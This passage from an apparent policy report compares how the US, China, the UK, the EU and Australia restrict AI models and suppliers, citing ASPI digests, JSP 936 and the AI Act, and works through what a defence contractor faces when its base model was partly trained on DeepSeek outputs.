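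The United States and China are also restricting access to their own AI technology. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. By July it had lifted the controls on Fable, but only trusted US organisations could use Mythos, according to *China may be closing the AI gates* (2026), a digest from the Australian think tank ASPI. China was meanwhile discussing limits on overseas access to its leading models, including open-weight ones. ASPI's *China moves to put AI models under export control* (2026) reports that by October China had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with an exemption for technology already in the public domain.

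A British or Australian customer could therefore lose access to a model even if it has not banned the supplier. JSP 936 recommends that staff check whether foreign export controls would stop the ministry from maintaining, changing or operating its AI. For the maintenance assistant, the contractor should keep its own copy of the base model and confirm that it is allowed to export the fine-tuned weights.

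### What changes from one customer to another

The table compares the main published measures. The Chinese row relies partly on press reports, because Beijing did not publish the orders on chips.

| Government | Banned suppliers | Technical standard | Proof required | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | DeepSeek, High Flyer and suppliers excluded by order | 110 NIST controls; no public AI framework yet | Self-assessment and searches for excluded products | Statutes, orders and contract clauses |
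| United Kingdom | None named in JSP 936 or the AI code | Defence Standard 05-138; ETSI EN 304 223 for AI | Evidence of competence, data provenance and testing; a cyber certificate if required | JSP 936 binds staff, contracts bind suppliers, and the AI code is voluntary |
| European Union | None named in the AI Act | Member states choose for military systems; Article 15 for high-risk civilian ones | None under the Act for exclusively military systems; technical documentation for high-risk civilian ones | Binding law, with military uses excluded |
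| Australia | DeepSeek, Kaspersky and TikTok | Commonwealth Technology Standard | Risk assessment, including foreign ownership | Directions bind federal bodies, which can bind suppliers by contract |
| China | Foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres, reportedly | None published for the alleged chip backdoors | Explanations and documents from Nvidia | Regulator's summons and unpublished orders |

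An American base model trained partly on DeepSeek's answers would face different rules in different countries. In Australia it is probably allowed, because DeepSeek did not supply it, but the contractor should ask the customer in writing. In Britain, JSP 936 does not ban it, but the team would have to ask where the training data came from and whether anyone could have tampered with them. For an exclusively military sale in the EU, the AI Act would not settle whether the model is allowed, so the contractor would need to check the member state's own rules.
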